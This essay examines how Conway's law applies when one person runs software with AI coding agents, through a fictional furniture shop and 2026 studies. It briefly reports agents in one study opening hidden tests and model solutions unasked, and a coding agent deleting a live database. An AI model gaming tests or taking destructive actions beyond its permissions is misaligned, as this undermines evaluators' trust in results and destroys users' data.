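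Later figures from Anthropic are higher. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervised, and Claude itself produced some of the ratings. The State of AI reports an internal poll of 130 research staff, in which the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. It also notes that Claude remains weak at choosing goals.

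Anthropic has also examined how people succeed with its coding agent, Claude Code. Success depended on how well people understood the problem they were solving, not on whether they had trained as programmers, and those with an intermediate understanding did nearly as well as experts. Dana could therefore take over the warehouse program without being a warehouse programmer, but would have to learn how the warehouse works, probably by talking to the people in it.

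### Smaller teams

Some companies already run teams of one or two. Corey Latislaw, who leads a division of the food delivery company Just Eat Takeaway.com, told LeadDev's *AI has us asking, does (team) size still matter?* (2026) that teams there now consist of one product manager, one developer and a group of agents. The product manager decides what the team should achieve, the developer handles architecture and judgement, and the agents do the delivery. Latislaw says such a team can move faster but gives no figures for speed, cost or faults, so the article is evidence that the company has reorganised, but doesn't yet establish how well the new teams work.

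Companies seem to change their code more readily than their teams. When the firm Multitudes asked engineering leaders whether they had changed anything to work better with AI, about half said yes. Of the changes they described, 67 per cent were to code, and relatively few were to people or processes. Roles that did change usually merged. For example, some developers took responsibility for a feature from start to finish.

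Manuel Pais, co-author of *Team Topologies*, doubts that companies will end up with a "miracle two-person team that can do everything". He expects a wider range of team sizes, depending on what makes a product stand out. Hannah Foxwell, co-founder of the company BIMP, sees emergencies as a limit, because somebody who understands the system has to be available whenever it fails. She puts the minimum for a sustainable on-call rota at four developers.

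Most of the larger figures in circulation are hypothetical rather than observed. In OpenAI's survey of 101 people, the median respondent would give up 40 per cent of their team's headcount for three months' access to the best agents. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes one of Anthropic's scenarios for the future, in which companies of 100 people do the work of 100,000.

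Reports of one-person products need the same care. In June 2025, the website builder Wix paid about 80 million dollars for Base44, a six-month-old service that creates apps from written descriptions. Headlines called it a solo company. Its founder, Maor Shlomo, was the sole owner, but TechCrunch reported that it had eight employees by the time of the sale. Shlomo got far with very few people, but Conway's law is about the people who work on a system, not who owns the company.

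### Code that agents keep changing

Most tests of agents end when the code first works, so they don't cover the changes a sole owner has to make later, such as adding discount codes to the shop next month or a second warehouse next year.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents on 36 problems, divided into 196 stages, with requirements that grow at each stage. An agent has to extend its own earlier code and is free to choose the internal structure, so a poor early decision makes later stages harder. None of the 15 agents tested solved a single problem from start to finish, and the best passed 14.8 per cent of the stages.

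The agents' Python code was 2.3 times as verbose as the code in 473 open-source Python projects, meaning more of it was redundant or duplicated. It was also twice as eroded, meaning more of its complexity sat in functions that were already complicated. The human projects also got worse over time, but less often and by less.

Stronger models have come out since this test, and they would probably pass more stages, but they may not write tidier code. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) summarises research in which more capable models tended to write more bloated and more tightly coupled code, and detailed instructions didn't prevent it. It also describes an experiment in which the share of tests that agents passed fell by an average of 27 percentage points when a task added structural requirements, such as particular layers. But Larsen and Moghaddam, also cited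 in the paper, found no change in the number of architectural flaws after real Java projects adopted agents. The most likely reason for the difference is that people in real projects reject or repair bad changes, which nobody does in a benchmark. If so, code quality depends on how much attention the owner gives it.

Agents can also help with tedious cleanup. Bingmann (2026), who has used agents daily since mid-2025, points out in *Vibe Coding, QWERTY, and US Healthcare* that an agent can rename a function and correct every use of it across thousands of files. Companies often skipped such work because it cost too much. Bingmann still finds changing old code much harder than writing new code, because a change to a function has to work with all the code that already uses it, and a new program has no such code yet.

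### Who understands the system?

Hipp and Adams both found that programmers who return to old code after a few years are partly unfamiliar with it. An owner who has agents write the code can be unfamiliar with it from the first day.

Ghimire and Damian explain that coding agents don't remember how the system works from one session to the next either, so developers write context files for them to read at the start of each session. These files describe where things are and often state rules, for example that the website's code must not use the warehouse's records directly. Ghimire and Damian checked 3,602 context files from 3,346 open-source projects and found that only about 2 per cent of the references to files and folders were real errors, a slightly lower rate than in the documents that projects write for people.

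The rules were less reliable. Of 184 rules about which parts of the code may use which, 33 were already broken when developers wrote them, and nearly all of those stayed broken. Developers had often described the architecture they wanted instead of the one they had. An agent that reads such a file will find code that contradicts its instructions. A sole owner has no colleague to point this out, and the file may be the only description of the system.

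The remaining safeguard is to read what the agents write, which takes time. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, and links this to Amdahl's law, the computing rule that the part of a job nobody can speed up limits how much faster the whole job gets.

Suppose Dana used to spend 16 hours of a 40-hour week writing code and the other 24 deciding what to build, checking it and keeping the shop running. If agents do all the writing instantly, the same work still takes 24 hours, so Dana becomes about 1.7 times as fast. To do the work of all fifteen of the shop's programmers, Dana would have to hand agents fourteen fifteenths of that work, including most of the deciding and checking. The real share is somewhat lower, because fifteen people spend part of their time keeping each other informed and Dana doesn't have to.

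Checking also gets harder as changes get bigger. *Maintainability in the age of coding agents*, an essay by a programmer who reviews changes to a fifteen-year-old system of more than a million lines, mentions a recent change of over 10,000 lines. If Dana can carefully read 300 lines an hour, a change that size would take more than 33 hours to read, and Dana would also have to work out how the new lines affect the rest of the system.

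Dana could have a second agent do the reading. The essay calls this "a short trip to madness", because somebody would still have to tell the second agent exactly what the system should do. That seems too harsh in general, since the second agent can catch plain mistakes without a perfect specification. But it can't tell whether the shop should refund the delivery charge when a customer returns only one of two chairs, unless Dana has decided this and written it down.

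### Writing it again instead

If AI can write code with so little effort, perhaps nobody needs to maintain it. An owner could keep a description of what the program should do and have an agent write a new version whenever something changes. It would then hardly matter if the old code was tangled or nobody understood it. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (Schieferdecker, 2026) describes a move in this direction, with code increasingly becoming an intermediate product and agents working from a lasting specification.

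For a small program with few users, replacing the code instead of learning how it works already makes sense. If Dana has a script that prints labels for the armchairs, it may be quicker to have AI write a new one than to have the old one explained.

A specification for the whole shop would have to include much more, because it must cover everything anyone relies on, including behaviour nobody promised. The essay on maintainability cites Hyrum's law, which states that with enough users, somebody will depend on every observable behaviour of a system. For example, the warehouse's label printer might work only because the invoicing program happens to list the heaviest item first. If nobody wrote that down, a new version might list items alphabetically, and the printer would produce the wrong labels.

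Old code has also been tested in use. Even if an agent wrote it, Dana has since corrected it, customers have found its faults, and it has run through the Christmas rush. A new version has had none of this testing, and a week spent steering an agent towards the right behaviour is lost if the next version starts from nothing. Regenerating code therefore saves work only where checking the new version takes less work than changing the old one.

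Automatic tests can reduce the work of checking. But Bingmann points out that each test is a dependency, because it has to change when the program's intended behaviour does. A specification and tests complete enough to regenerate the entire shop safely would be a large body of precise text that somebody has to understand and keep up to date, as people now do with code.

Dana would have a better chance regenerating one module at a time behind an interface that stays the same. This is a new use of Parnas's information hiding, since the rest of the system shouldn't depend on which version of the module is running. Bingmann suggests checking an interface by building several implementations of it. If two agents separately write an invoicing program from the same description and the warehouse can work with either, the description probably covers what the warehouse needs. If only one works, the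 description is missing something. This approach depends on the modular design that agents tend to erode, so the owner has to protect the boundaries between modules even if nobody reads the code inside them.

Some parts of a system can't be rebuilt from scratch. Customers' orders, payments and addresses carry over from one version to the next, so any new program has to read the records that every earlier one wrote.

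## Does the law apply to a team of AI agents run by one person?

Dana could give the whole furniture shop to one coding agent, but several products now let an agent pass parts of a job to others. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) describes how this works in OpenAI's Codex. A main agent starts a *subagent* with a message describing its job. The subagent works on the same files but keeps its own conversation, and reports back when it finishes.

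Suppose Dana's main agent starts four subagents, one each for the website, payments, invoicing and warehouse programs. If Dana counts as the designer, the whole system still maps to one point and the law predicts nothing about its shape. But if each subagent counts as the designer of its program, the shop has four designers again, and it matters what they know about each other's work. By Conway's reasoning, four subagents that exchanged nothing could produce only one of the 64 possible designs, the one in which no two programs have an interface.

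### Limited context and cheap regrouping

Conway's law might apply again because each agent works only from its context, which consists of its instructions, its conversation and the files it has opened. The payments agent might store prices in cents while the invoicing agent, which has never opened the payments agent's files, expects euros. Each program works on its own, but together they bill the customer 40,000 euros for a 400-euro armchair.

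Agents' speed makes such clashes harder to catch. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) points out that warnings about conflicting changes help human programmers because their changes take hours, but agents can finish theirs in seconds. It therefore treats coordination as a scheduling problem to solve before the agents start.

On the other side, Conway's argument needs an organisation that can't easily start new conversations, and agents are much more flexible. The invoicing agent can open a file to learn how payments stores its prices, without a meeting. Dana can also close four agents and start six with different jobs a minute later. Conway thought embarrassment kept managers from reorganising, but nobody minds when Dana replaces an agent. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes a small but fast-growing group of systems that search for a suitable arrangement of agents,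 in some cases for each task.

Restarting an agent can help. Lyu and colleagues let single agents work on large programs for 8 to 12 hours, until progress slowed. They then either let the same conversation continue or cleared it every three hours, so that the agent returned to its code with no memory of writing it. The restarted agent was ahead over the first hour in all six comparisons, although the final scores were usually close. In one comparison, the agent that kept its history spent an hour on the only open item in its notes, and six hours later it still passed only the same tests as before.

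But regrouping agents doesn't move the boundaries in code they have already written, just as reorganising people didn't. Dividing work among agents also adds cost. Lyu and colleagues gave randomly chosen tasks to a single agent and to an agent with subagents. The agent with subagents passed only about 1 to 5 percentage points more of the hidden tests and cost 2.6 to 3.8 times as much. With equal spending, the single agent did as well or better. Dana may therefore have little reason to divide the labour for much of the shop's work.

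### Two agents, one specification

If agents can't consult each other, their instructions have to include everything they need to agree on. *The Specification Gap* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) tested how complete those instructions have to be, using 51 Python tasks. Each task was to write a class, a set of functions that work on the same stored data. Either one agent wrote the whole class, or two agents wrote alternating functions without contact and a program joined the results.

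Chacón Sartori made disagreement likely by telling one agent always to store data in lists and the other always to use dictionaries, which find an item by its key. The pair also couldn't see the code that sets up the stored data, while the single agent could. The table shows the average share of tests passed.

| What the specification contained | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full descriptions with examples | 88.6% | 58.2% |
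| Full descriptions without examples | 77.8% | 43.0% |
| Simplified descriptions that don't name the data structure | 66.0% | 36.5% |
| Only the functions' names and inputs | 55.8% | 24.6% |

A full description might read that a function should "add to the job_listings list", which tells both agents to use a list, whatever each would choose by default. The simplified version is just "Publish positions". Removing detail lowered the scores of the pair and the single agent by about the same amount, so the gap between them stayed at roughly 30 to 35 points. The average gap was similar when the experiment was repeated with a smaller model.

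Part of the gap came from hiding the set-up code. In a further experiment with 50 tasks, hiding it lowered a single agent's score by 11 points and a pair's by 15. But when the agents could all see it, two agents still scored 16 points lower than one. Chacón Sartori concludes that working independently lowers scores even when no information is missing. The experiment doesn't fully support this, because the two agents still had opposite instructions about lists and dictionaries. Two copies of the same model with the same instructions might choose the same structure more often, but the experiment didn't test such a pair.

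The split was also unusually bad. Parnas would have given the stored data to one module and let the others use it through a few functions. Here both agents worked directly on the same data, so the experiment shows what happens when Dana splits one module between two agents. It didn't test how they would do with a module each and a clear interface.

Chacón Sartori then tried to repair the damage with a third agent that merged the two halves. In this experiment, the first two agents worked only from names and inputs, and simply joining their code passed no tests.

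| What the merging agent received | Tests passed |
|---|---|
| Names and inputs only | 52.7% |
| Names and inputs, and a list of the conflicts | 52.7% |
| The full specification | 88.9% |
| The full specification and a list of the conflicts | 82.3% |

With the full specification, the merging agent did as well as a single agent that had written everything from it (88.3 per cent). Chacón Sartori takes this as evidence that a good specification is enough to recover from poor coordination. But the merging agent had both the full specification and both halves of the code, so it may have rewritten whatever didn't fit. In that case, putting one agent in charge of the whole design solved the problem, much as Brooks would have advised.

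Conflicts of this kind may be rarer in real projects. In *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, Xia, Wu and Park (2026) looked for changes that pass their tests separately but fail when combined. This happened in 97 per cent of runs on tasks they constructed around code from Django, a popular framework for building websites. It happened in only one of 834 runs on 417 pairs of changes that Django's developers had accepted. Review may already have removed most conflicts from those changes, and Xia and colleagues warn that the 97 per cent figure doesn't estimate how common the problem is. When they sent an agent a message describing the other, finished change, 82 per cent of the failing runs recovered.

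Whether a team of agents succeeds seems to depend a good deal on how tightly the work is connected. In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026), one agent completed a tightly coupled change in three out of three attempts, while agents that divided it succeeded in two out of six. With independent repairs of the same size, both arrangements succeeded every time. The samples are tiny, but the results are in the direction Parnas would have expected.

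### Who messages whom

Agents that can talk to each other leave exact records, which researchers studying companies rarely have. *When Agents Coordinate* (Destefanis and Aste, 2026) uses these logs to draw a network for each of 1,902 runs. The points are agents and files, and the lines are messages, file writes and file reads, each with a timestamp. Teams had up to eight agents in the main experiments and up to sixteen in an extension, and all used Claude Sonnet 4.6.

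The teams did two kinds of task. In the shared-specification task, the team wrote one function to process orders, but each agent received only part of the function's description and didn't know which parts the others had. In the chain task, each agent wrote one or more consecutive steps of a calculation and had to agree with the agents writing adjacent steps on what to pass between them. The table shows the average number of other agents each agent kept in contact with, counting two agents as in contact only if one had sent the other at least two messages.

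| Agents in the team | Possible contacts per agent | Shared specification | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 3 | 2.92 | 1.57 |
| 8 | 7 | 5.47 | 2.99 |

Nearly every pair of agents communicated when each needed information from all the others, but they communicated much less when the dependencies formed a chain. Thompson would have predicted this, since communication followed the dependencies in the work. The result also fits the descriptive form of the mirroring hypothesis. It doesn't test Conway's claim that communication shapes design, because the researchers had already decided how to divide each task.

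The teams also avoided some of the growth in communication that worried Brooks. On a longer chain of sixteen steps, teams of eight sent 47.0 messages on average and teams of sixteen sent 46.8, although the number of possible pairs of agents rises from 28 to 120. The larger teams mostly stopped writing to individual agents and messaged everyone at once.

Shared files could replace many messages too. When Destefanis and Aste made eight agents coordinate only through files, the agents produced about 42 per cent fewer tokens (the word fragments that models process) on the shared-specification task. On the chain task, agents under the same rule produced 10 per cent more, because they were already passing their work along in files.

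When eight agents worked from a specification in four parts, four of them had nothing to contribute at the start. These four kept the others busy, sending 62 per cent of all the messages because they had to ask for everything. Conway's complaint about managers who put too many people on a design seems to apply to Dana too.

The most interesting failure was in an eight-step invoice calculation. Teams of two and four agents succeeded in nine runs out of ten, and teams of eight failed all ten. The difficulty was whether to round at each step or once at the end. If the tax on each of three chairs is 1.004 euros, rounding each amount gives a total of 3.00 euros and rounding the sum gives 3.01. The agent writing step seven had instructions to pass on unrounded tax, and the one writing step eight had instructions to round everything at the end. In the smaller teams, one agent wrote both steps and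 could see that the instructions belonged together.

The teams of eight discussed rounding in every run but never settled it. Their modules failed to connect, contrary to Conway's assumption that designers who negotiate can connect them. Destefanis and Aste conclude that every interface needs an owner, an agent responsible for both sides. We can't tell from ten runs of one invented task how often this happens, though the failure was very consistent.

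Some of their other results vary a lot. On the shared-specification task, identical settings produced an average of 31 messages in one batch of runs and 2 in another. The agents also opened the hidden tests in 234 runs and the model solution in 77, although nobody had asked them to. Destefanis and Aste repeated some of the eight-agent runs on the shared-specification task with harmless substitutes for these files, and the effect of coordinating through files remained. They didn't repeat the chain task this way, but access to the answers would hardly explain why all ten teams got the rounding wrong.

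### A description that every agent reads

Agents that never exchange a message can still share a description of the system, such as the context files that Ghimire and Damian checked. The researchers estimated that few of the references to files and folders in these context files were wrong. A program failed to find 5.3 per cent of 41,090 references, and the researchers judged that 42 per cent of a sample of the missing ones were real mistakes. When code moved, developers corrected 61 per cent of the references that became outdated, mostly in the same change.

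Developers also write down where things are in a project far more often for agents than for people. Context files in 3,227 projects contained this kind of information, but only 521 of those projects had any in their README, the introductory document for human readers. Some of what colleagues used to tell a newcomer now goes into a file that every agent on the project can read.

Ghimire and Damian confirmed that 33 rules about which parts of the code may use which were broken from the start. They think the true number is higher, because their checker counted only connections visible in the code itself, not those made while the program runs. If Dana's context file includes the false claim that invoicing never reads the warehouse's records, every agent that trusts the file starts with the same mistake, so the agents' assumptions match each other but not the code.

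The researchers also compared commits (recorded changes) that carried traces of an agent with other commits. The agent-assisted commits broke a rule in 0.29 per cent of cases and the others in 0.16 per cent, but this difference rests on 14 breaks in 7,480 commits and could easily be chance. The researchers did not look at how many agents worked on each project, so the study shows how reliable the shared description is but not how well teams coordinate through it.

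### Agents that play a company

In 2023, researchers tried to organise agents by copying software companies. According to Chacón Sartori, MetaGPT's agents act as architect, engineer and tester and pass structured documents to each other, while ChatDev simulates a software company whose agents chat. In both systems, the work moves from role to role in a prescribed order.

These roles divide the work by stage, but Conway's law is about who designs which module. If one engineer agent writes all the code, every module maps to that agent, no matter how many manager and tester agents there are. Brooks's surgical team likewise makes one person responsible for all the code.

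Newer systems also divide the product. In *CodeTeam* (Wang et al., 2026), several architect agents compete to design a program, and a chief technology officer agent chooses the winner. Developer agents then each receive their own part, and a quality-assurance agent sends back faults for repair. Wang et al. argue that this reduces how much each agent has to keep in its context while keeping the program consistent. Programs with many connections between modules remained difficult.

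*Escaping the Anthropomorphic Trap* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that organizing AI agents like a company is a mistake. It argues that programmers adopted modules, information hiding and hierarchies largely because people can hold only about seven things in mind at once. A language model can take in a very large amount of code at a time but keeps no lasting memory of it. If the rest of the system is hidden, the model has to guess at information it could have used. Dividing the work into roles loses more information, because a developer agent has to summarize what it has worked out in a few paragraphs of English, and a tester agent then tries to reconstruct it from that summary.

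They also imagine a chain of roles in which a product manager agent receives a vague request, fills the gaps with invented details and passes them on. The architect, developer and tester agents then carry out the wrong plan perfectly. They would rather have agents coordinate through the code and the records around it, as social insects do through what they build.

Wang and colleagues accept that roles help people understand what agents are doing, hold somebody accountable and work alongside the agents, and that software needs interfaces that suit people. Modules also control dependencies and make it possible to check and change parts separately. The researchers object to using an arrangement designed for people to structure work among agents.

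The argument comes without an experiment, and the evidence from elsewhere is mixed. A single agent lost 11 points when Chacón Sartori hid the set-up code, which suggests that withholding information hurts. Destefanis and Aste found that telling one agent it was the coordinator didn't make it the centre of the team's messages or reliably improve results, so a job title alone does little. But models that can take in a great deal of text don't use all of it equally well, so an agent with everything in its context may still lose track of what matters. Lyu and colleagues' agents often worked faster after losing their history, which suggests that a narrower view can help an agent, as it can a person.

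### Four networks

If agents form something like an organisation, researchers should be able to test whether it affects the software as a human organisation does. In *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (September 2026), Wang and Liu propose such a test. They suggest that how agents delegate work to each other and what information they share may influence software, in addition to communication between people. They call this the augmented Conway hypothesis and define it with four networks.

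| Network | An example from Dana's shop |
|---|---|
| Human communication | None, since Dana works alone |
| Agent delegation | The main agent gives the invoices to a subagent |
| Shared context | The payments and invoicing agents rely on the same description of prices |
| Software dependency | The checkout page and the refunds file often change together |

Wang and Liu would collect all four from real projects and convert them to the same set of points, such as modules or tasks, to compare them. They would check whether people talk, agents delegate or agents share context across each dependency between modules. They would then measure rework, conflicts between changes, delays and defects. The hypothesis holds if delegation and shared context help explain these results beyond what human communication explains.

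Wang and Liu haven't collected the data to test this proposal, and they say it's an open question whether their framework is right. Most of the outcomes they list also concern how smoothly the work goes, as in the normative form of the mirroring hypothesis. Agents might have fewer conflicts when they share context across dependencies, even if the software's modules don't resemble the division of work among the agents.

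A sole owner like Dana would make a convenient test case, because there are no human conversations to account for and any effect would have to come from the agents. But if one main agent delegates to every subagent, the delegation network is always a star with the main agent in the middle. It looks the same whether invoicing depends on payments or on the warehouse, so it can't explain why some modules are connected and others aren't. The explanation would have to come from shared context.

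It would also be hard to tell whether the team's structure shaped the software or the reverse. A main agent usually reads the code before dividing a job, so the agents may match the modules because the modules were there first. Researchers could avoid this problem by having differently arranged teams of agents build the same new program from scratch, which is far cheaper than hiring several companies to do it.

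### Does the code take the shape of the team?

No study seems to have tested whether the boundaries between modules follow the boundaries between agents, though some have studied related questions. *LLM Consortium for Software Design Refinement* (2026) ranks twelve arrangements of agents by the quality of the designs they produce. In *Collaborative LLM Agents for C4 Software Architecture Design Automation* (2025), several agents drew broader and more complex architecture diagrams than a single agent did, but the single agent's were clearer and more consistent. The added complexity may resemble Yourdon and Constantine's description of programmers who produce more modules than a problem needs.

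Lyu and colleagues came closest, because they measured the code itself. They chose three programs that are hard to rebuild: a viewer for differences between files, a tool that shrinks web style sheets, and a compiler. Either a single agent or a main agent with up to 20 subagents worked until its time ran out. The table compares typical results at equal spending, for an older and a newer OpenAI model, with the original human-written programs.

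| Who wrote the code | Files | Functions | Average lines per function | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 1 | 113 | 33 | 4,193 |
| Team (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 20 | 443 | 24 | 11,418 |
| One agent (GPT-6.1 Sol) | 21 | 331 | 30 | 8,341 |
| Team (GPT-6.1 Sol) | 26 | 616 | 21 | 16,130 |
| Original programmers | 99 | 1,671 | 18 | 27,030 |

With the older model, the single agent typically put everything in one file, much as Teller predicted for a programmer working alone, while the team divided its code into 20. The researchers had told the main agent to split the program into modules, give each one to a subagent and never let two subagents write the same file. At least some of the extra files must come from that instruction, even though the result looks like Conway's law at work. For the file-difference viewer, the researchers also gave the instruction to a single agent,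 and found that the instruction accounted for at most a quarter of the team's lead in tests passed after four hours. They give no such figure for the structure of the code.

The link looks weaker with the newer model, which wrote 21 files when working alone. *Define Boundaries Before Deploying Agents*, a practitioner's guide, says that Conway's law still applies and that people must set the boundaries in advance, because agents tend to write everything into a few large files. That tendency fits the older model better than the newer one, and the guide bases its claim on one engineer's experience.

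Another case is closer to Conway's argument. Lyu and colleagues had agents rebuild an interpreter for the programming language Lua. The main agent wrote the core, and nine subagents wrote one standard library each. A single agent working on the same program did better overall, passing 76 tests that the team failed. In 69 of these, two of the libraries needed access to the core's record of which functions are running, and no agent had built the connection.

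They ran each arrangement only once, so the result could be partly luck. Still, Conway would have predicted it for designers who never agreed on an interface. Dana could have avoided it by giving the core and those two libraries to the same agent, but that would have required knowing, before any of the three existed, that they would have to connect.

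## What coordination remains when every system has one owner?

A gap like the one in the Lua interpreter can also appear between systems that each have a single owner. Conway's argument applies at any level of detail, so a point in his drawing can stand for a subagent, a person or a department. If every system in a company has one owner, the law predicts nothing about the inside of each system, but it still predicts gaps between systems whose owners don't talk.

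Suppose the furniture company has grown and runs six systems: the online shop, payments, the warehouse, deliveries, supplier orders and customer service. Each used to have a team of five, but coding agents now let one person do a team's work. Dana keeps the shop, Emil takes payments, Farah takes the warehouse, and three colleagues take the rest. Each team had 10 pairs of teammates, and all 60 of those pairs are gone. But the six owners still form 15 pairs, as many as the six teams did.

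To see how this affects people's time, suppose each pair of teammates needs to coordinate for half an hour a week, and for each pair of systems, one person from each side needs to coordinate with the other for an hour a week.

| | Six teams of five | Six sole owners |
|---|---|---|
| People | 30 | 6 |
| Pairs inside systems | 60 | 0 |
| Pairs of systems | 15 | 15 |
| Working hours spent inside systems | 60 | 0 |
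| Working hours spent between systems | 30 | 30 |
| Hours per person | 3 | 5 |

The company spends a third as many hours on coordination, but each remaining person spends more time on it. In a team of five, one member could keep in touch with the warehouse and another with payments. Dana has to coordinate with all five other owners.

The count assumes that the owners of every pair of systems have something to discuss, which is rarely true. It also assumes six systems with six owners. If agents let three people own two systems each, only three pairs of owners remain, and Dana might own both sides of the interface between the shop and payments. But the company could keep its thirty programmers and give each of them a system, and thirty owners form 435 pairs. So whether agents reduce coordination between systems depends on whether the company uses them to employ fewer people or to build more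 systems.

Amazon grew from three services to over two hundred, according to *A return to two-pizza culture* (All Things Distributed, 2026), an essay by the company's technology chief, Werner Vogels. Amazon's rule was that two pizzas should be enough to feed any team. The teams stayed small, but the owners of each service had to coordinate with the teams whose services they depended on. Teams that used to own a problem from end to end began to need agreement from several others before writing any code.

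Systems that start with one person may not stay that way either. In early 2026, an Amazon scientist, Thomas Delteil, spent a night with a coding agent building the first prototype of what became Amazon Quick desktop. Within hours of the demonstration, the activity feed, the memory, the knowledge graph and the software that runs the agents each had its own owner. Agents didn't keep the team small as more people came to rely on the product. It now has hundreds of thousands of daily users, and several hundred people work on it. Vogels considers this the natural path of a popular product.

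### What the owners still have to settle

Emil can have an agent read the warehouse program at any time, so Emil no longer has to ask Farah how it works. But *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) lists things an agent can't recover from the code, such as which approach somebody tried and rejected, which team owns a field, and what unit the field is in. If the warehouse program stores a "delivery date", it might be the day the sofa leaves the warehouse or the day the customer receives it. If Dana mistakes the first for the second, the shop will promise every sofa a day early.

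Systems with separate owners can still share definitions. All six systems use the word "customer", so if Dana starts counting people who only asked for a catalogue, the accounts and the customer service figures change too. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Contract-Centered Architecture for Scalable and Manageable Agentic Runtimes*, suggest treating the architecture as a contract that sets out who owns each part, what it guarantees and how quickly it may change. In their model, a business function may change within hours or weeks, but the company's shared data definitions change much more slowly. They want decision rights over the two to stay separate even when one team builds both. They draw this from Conway's law and don't test it, but it explains why owning a bigger system doesn't give Dana the right to redefine "customer".

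Siddiqi (2026), in *The system around the code*, argues that programming was always only part of the job, which also includes data that has to survive, contracts with other systems, money, security, legal compliance, monitoring and "the pager at 3am". In July 2025, a coding agent deleted entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's live database. Siddiqi blames a setup that let the agent reach live data while working on a program in development, and the remedy was to keep development separate from live data. The furniture company needs this rule in all six systems. If one owner doesn't follow it and that system can reach the shared customer records, all the records are at risk, so somebody has to be responsible for the rule itself. Debois (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Scale Themselves. Neither Do Your Teams*, likewise recommends an accountable owner for any equipment that several people's agents share.

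Legal duties also cross system boundaries. A customer in Europe can ask the company to delete their personal data, and if that data is in all six systems, all six owners have to act on the request. Tax law may require Emil to keep the invoices, so Dana can't just tell an agent to delete everything.

Covering nights is harder still. Foxwell, whose minimum for an on-call rota was four developers, told LeadDev that smaller teams end up handing their support to a separate group of specialists. The six owners could each be on call one week in six. But whoever is on call has to understand the system that fails, so each owner would have to learn the other five systems and keep up as agents change them. That would bring back much of the communication that single ownership had removed.

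Agents can do some of this work. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes a deployed system whose agents answer routine questions that would otherwise go to the on-call engineer. This works when the documentation is good enough. The hardest case is when the documentation no longer matches the live system and nobody knows the answers are out of date, and a system with one owner has fewer people who could notice.

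### Whose consent a change needs

Wang and Liu explain the problem of accepting risk with a small change to an order system. Every order is either active or cancelled, but "cancelled" covers both orders that customers cancelled and orders that the system closed because payment didn't arrive in time. The company wants a third status, "expired", for the second kind. Agents can quickly add it to every program. But they can't decide what should happen if payment arrives after an order expires or how an old app should treat a status it doesn't recognize, and they can't say whether anyone can tell which of last year's cancelled orders had expired.

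If Dana has the final say over both orders and payments, Dana can answer these questions and accept whatever risk remains. If Dana decides about orders and Emil about payments, and neither can overrule the other, both have to accept the change. Wang and Liu call this distribution of authority an organisation's *responsibility topology*. Either one person or body has the final authority to accept the risk of any change, or several must each consent in their own areas.

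The number of people or agents in a company doesn't determine whether one person has the final say. A founder who goes from one agent to twenty still has it, and so does one who hires contractors and reviewers. But two engineers share it if each has a right of refusal that the other can't take away.

The six owners in the furniture company could therefore be either. If a technical director can overrule all of them, the director makes the final decisions and has to understand six systems well enough to judge their risks. Wang and Liu expect changes to queue up for the director, because agents produce them faster than one person can assess them, and the director then starts to rely on summaries. If nobody can overrule the owners, Dana can still add a new button to the shop alone, but the "expired" status has to wait for Emil.

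Even when Emil says yes, the wait can waste work, because the other owners' agents may already be working when the new status becomes official. An agreement between two people can then undo a day of agents' work in systems whose owners weren't at the meeting. According to Wang and Liu, each task needs its own response. An agent that already uses the new definition can continue, but one that still treats every closed order as cancelled has to plan again. An analysis of late payments has to be checked again, and an attempt to relabel old orders by guesswork should stop.

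Wang and Liu don't think a company should add decision-makers just because it is busy. If it has too few people to check changes, more agents or outside reviewers may help without changing who makes the final decision. But laws, contracts, professional qualifications or a rule against one person controlling a whole transaction can require separate consent, however productive the agents are. A bank or an auditor might insist, for example, that whoever changes the refund program get someone else to approve the change.

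Their framework is untested, and it leaves out emergency decisions. If payments fail while Emil is asleep, the company needs to have agreed in advance what the person on call may do. The framework also doesn't explain how to tell whether someone has a real right to refuse or is just asked out of habit, although Wang and Liu advise comparing the written rules, the technical permissions and what people do in practice.

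### When the only person who knows a system leaves

An area can also lose its decision-maker. Consent to the "expired" status is still pending if Emil hasn't answered, but nobody can give it if Emil has left and no one has taken over payments.

Researchers measure this kind of exposure by the *truck factor*, the smallest number of people whose departure would put a project in serious trouble. A system with a sole owner has a truck factor of one by design. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) estimated it for 1,932 popular open-source projects by finding the smallest group who were main authors for at least half the files. It was one in 57 per cent of the projects and two in another 25 per cent. In 315 projects, everyone in this group had left at some point, and 128 of those projects survived because somebody new took over.

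Nourry, Kondo and colleagues (2024), in *Myth*, repeated the study with 36,464 projects, many of them smaller. About 90 per cent had lost all their core developers at least once, and only 27 per cent of those projects found a new one. In the earlier study, 16 per cent had lost all their core developers. Avelino and colleagues counted a developer as gone only if somebody else had changed the project at least a year after the developer's last change, whereas Nourry and colleagues seem to have counted any developer who was inactive for a year. Their 90 per cent therefore probably includes projects that were inactive because they were complete.

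| | Avelino and colleagues | Nourry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 1,932 | 36,464 |
| Lost all core developers | 16% | about 90% |
| Of those, found a new one | 41% | 27% |

A company has an advantage over these volunteers because it can order somebody to take over. Avelino and colleagues surveyed 33 people who had rescued projects and found that their main obstacles were lack of time and difficulty getting permission to change the code. The furniture company can give Farah access to the payments program today, but it can't as easily give Farah the time, since Farah already has the warehouse.

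AI may make the exposure harder to see. *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models* (2025) recalculated the truck factors of 24 projects under five assumptions about how much AI had contributed. Of the 120 results, 86 were lower than before, typically by two developers, and one was higher. Wheeler (2026), in *The Substrate Collapse*, argues that the measure no longer works at all. It assumes that people understand the code they wrote, but a project's history now shows only who accepted the code, and that person may have studied it closely or not read it. Emil's payments program might have a measured truck factor of one even though nobody understands it.

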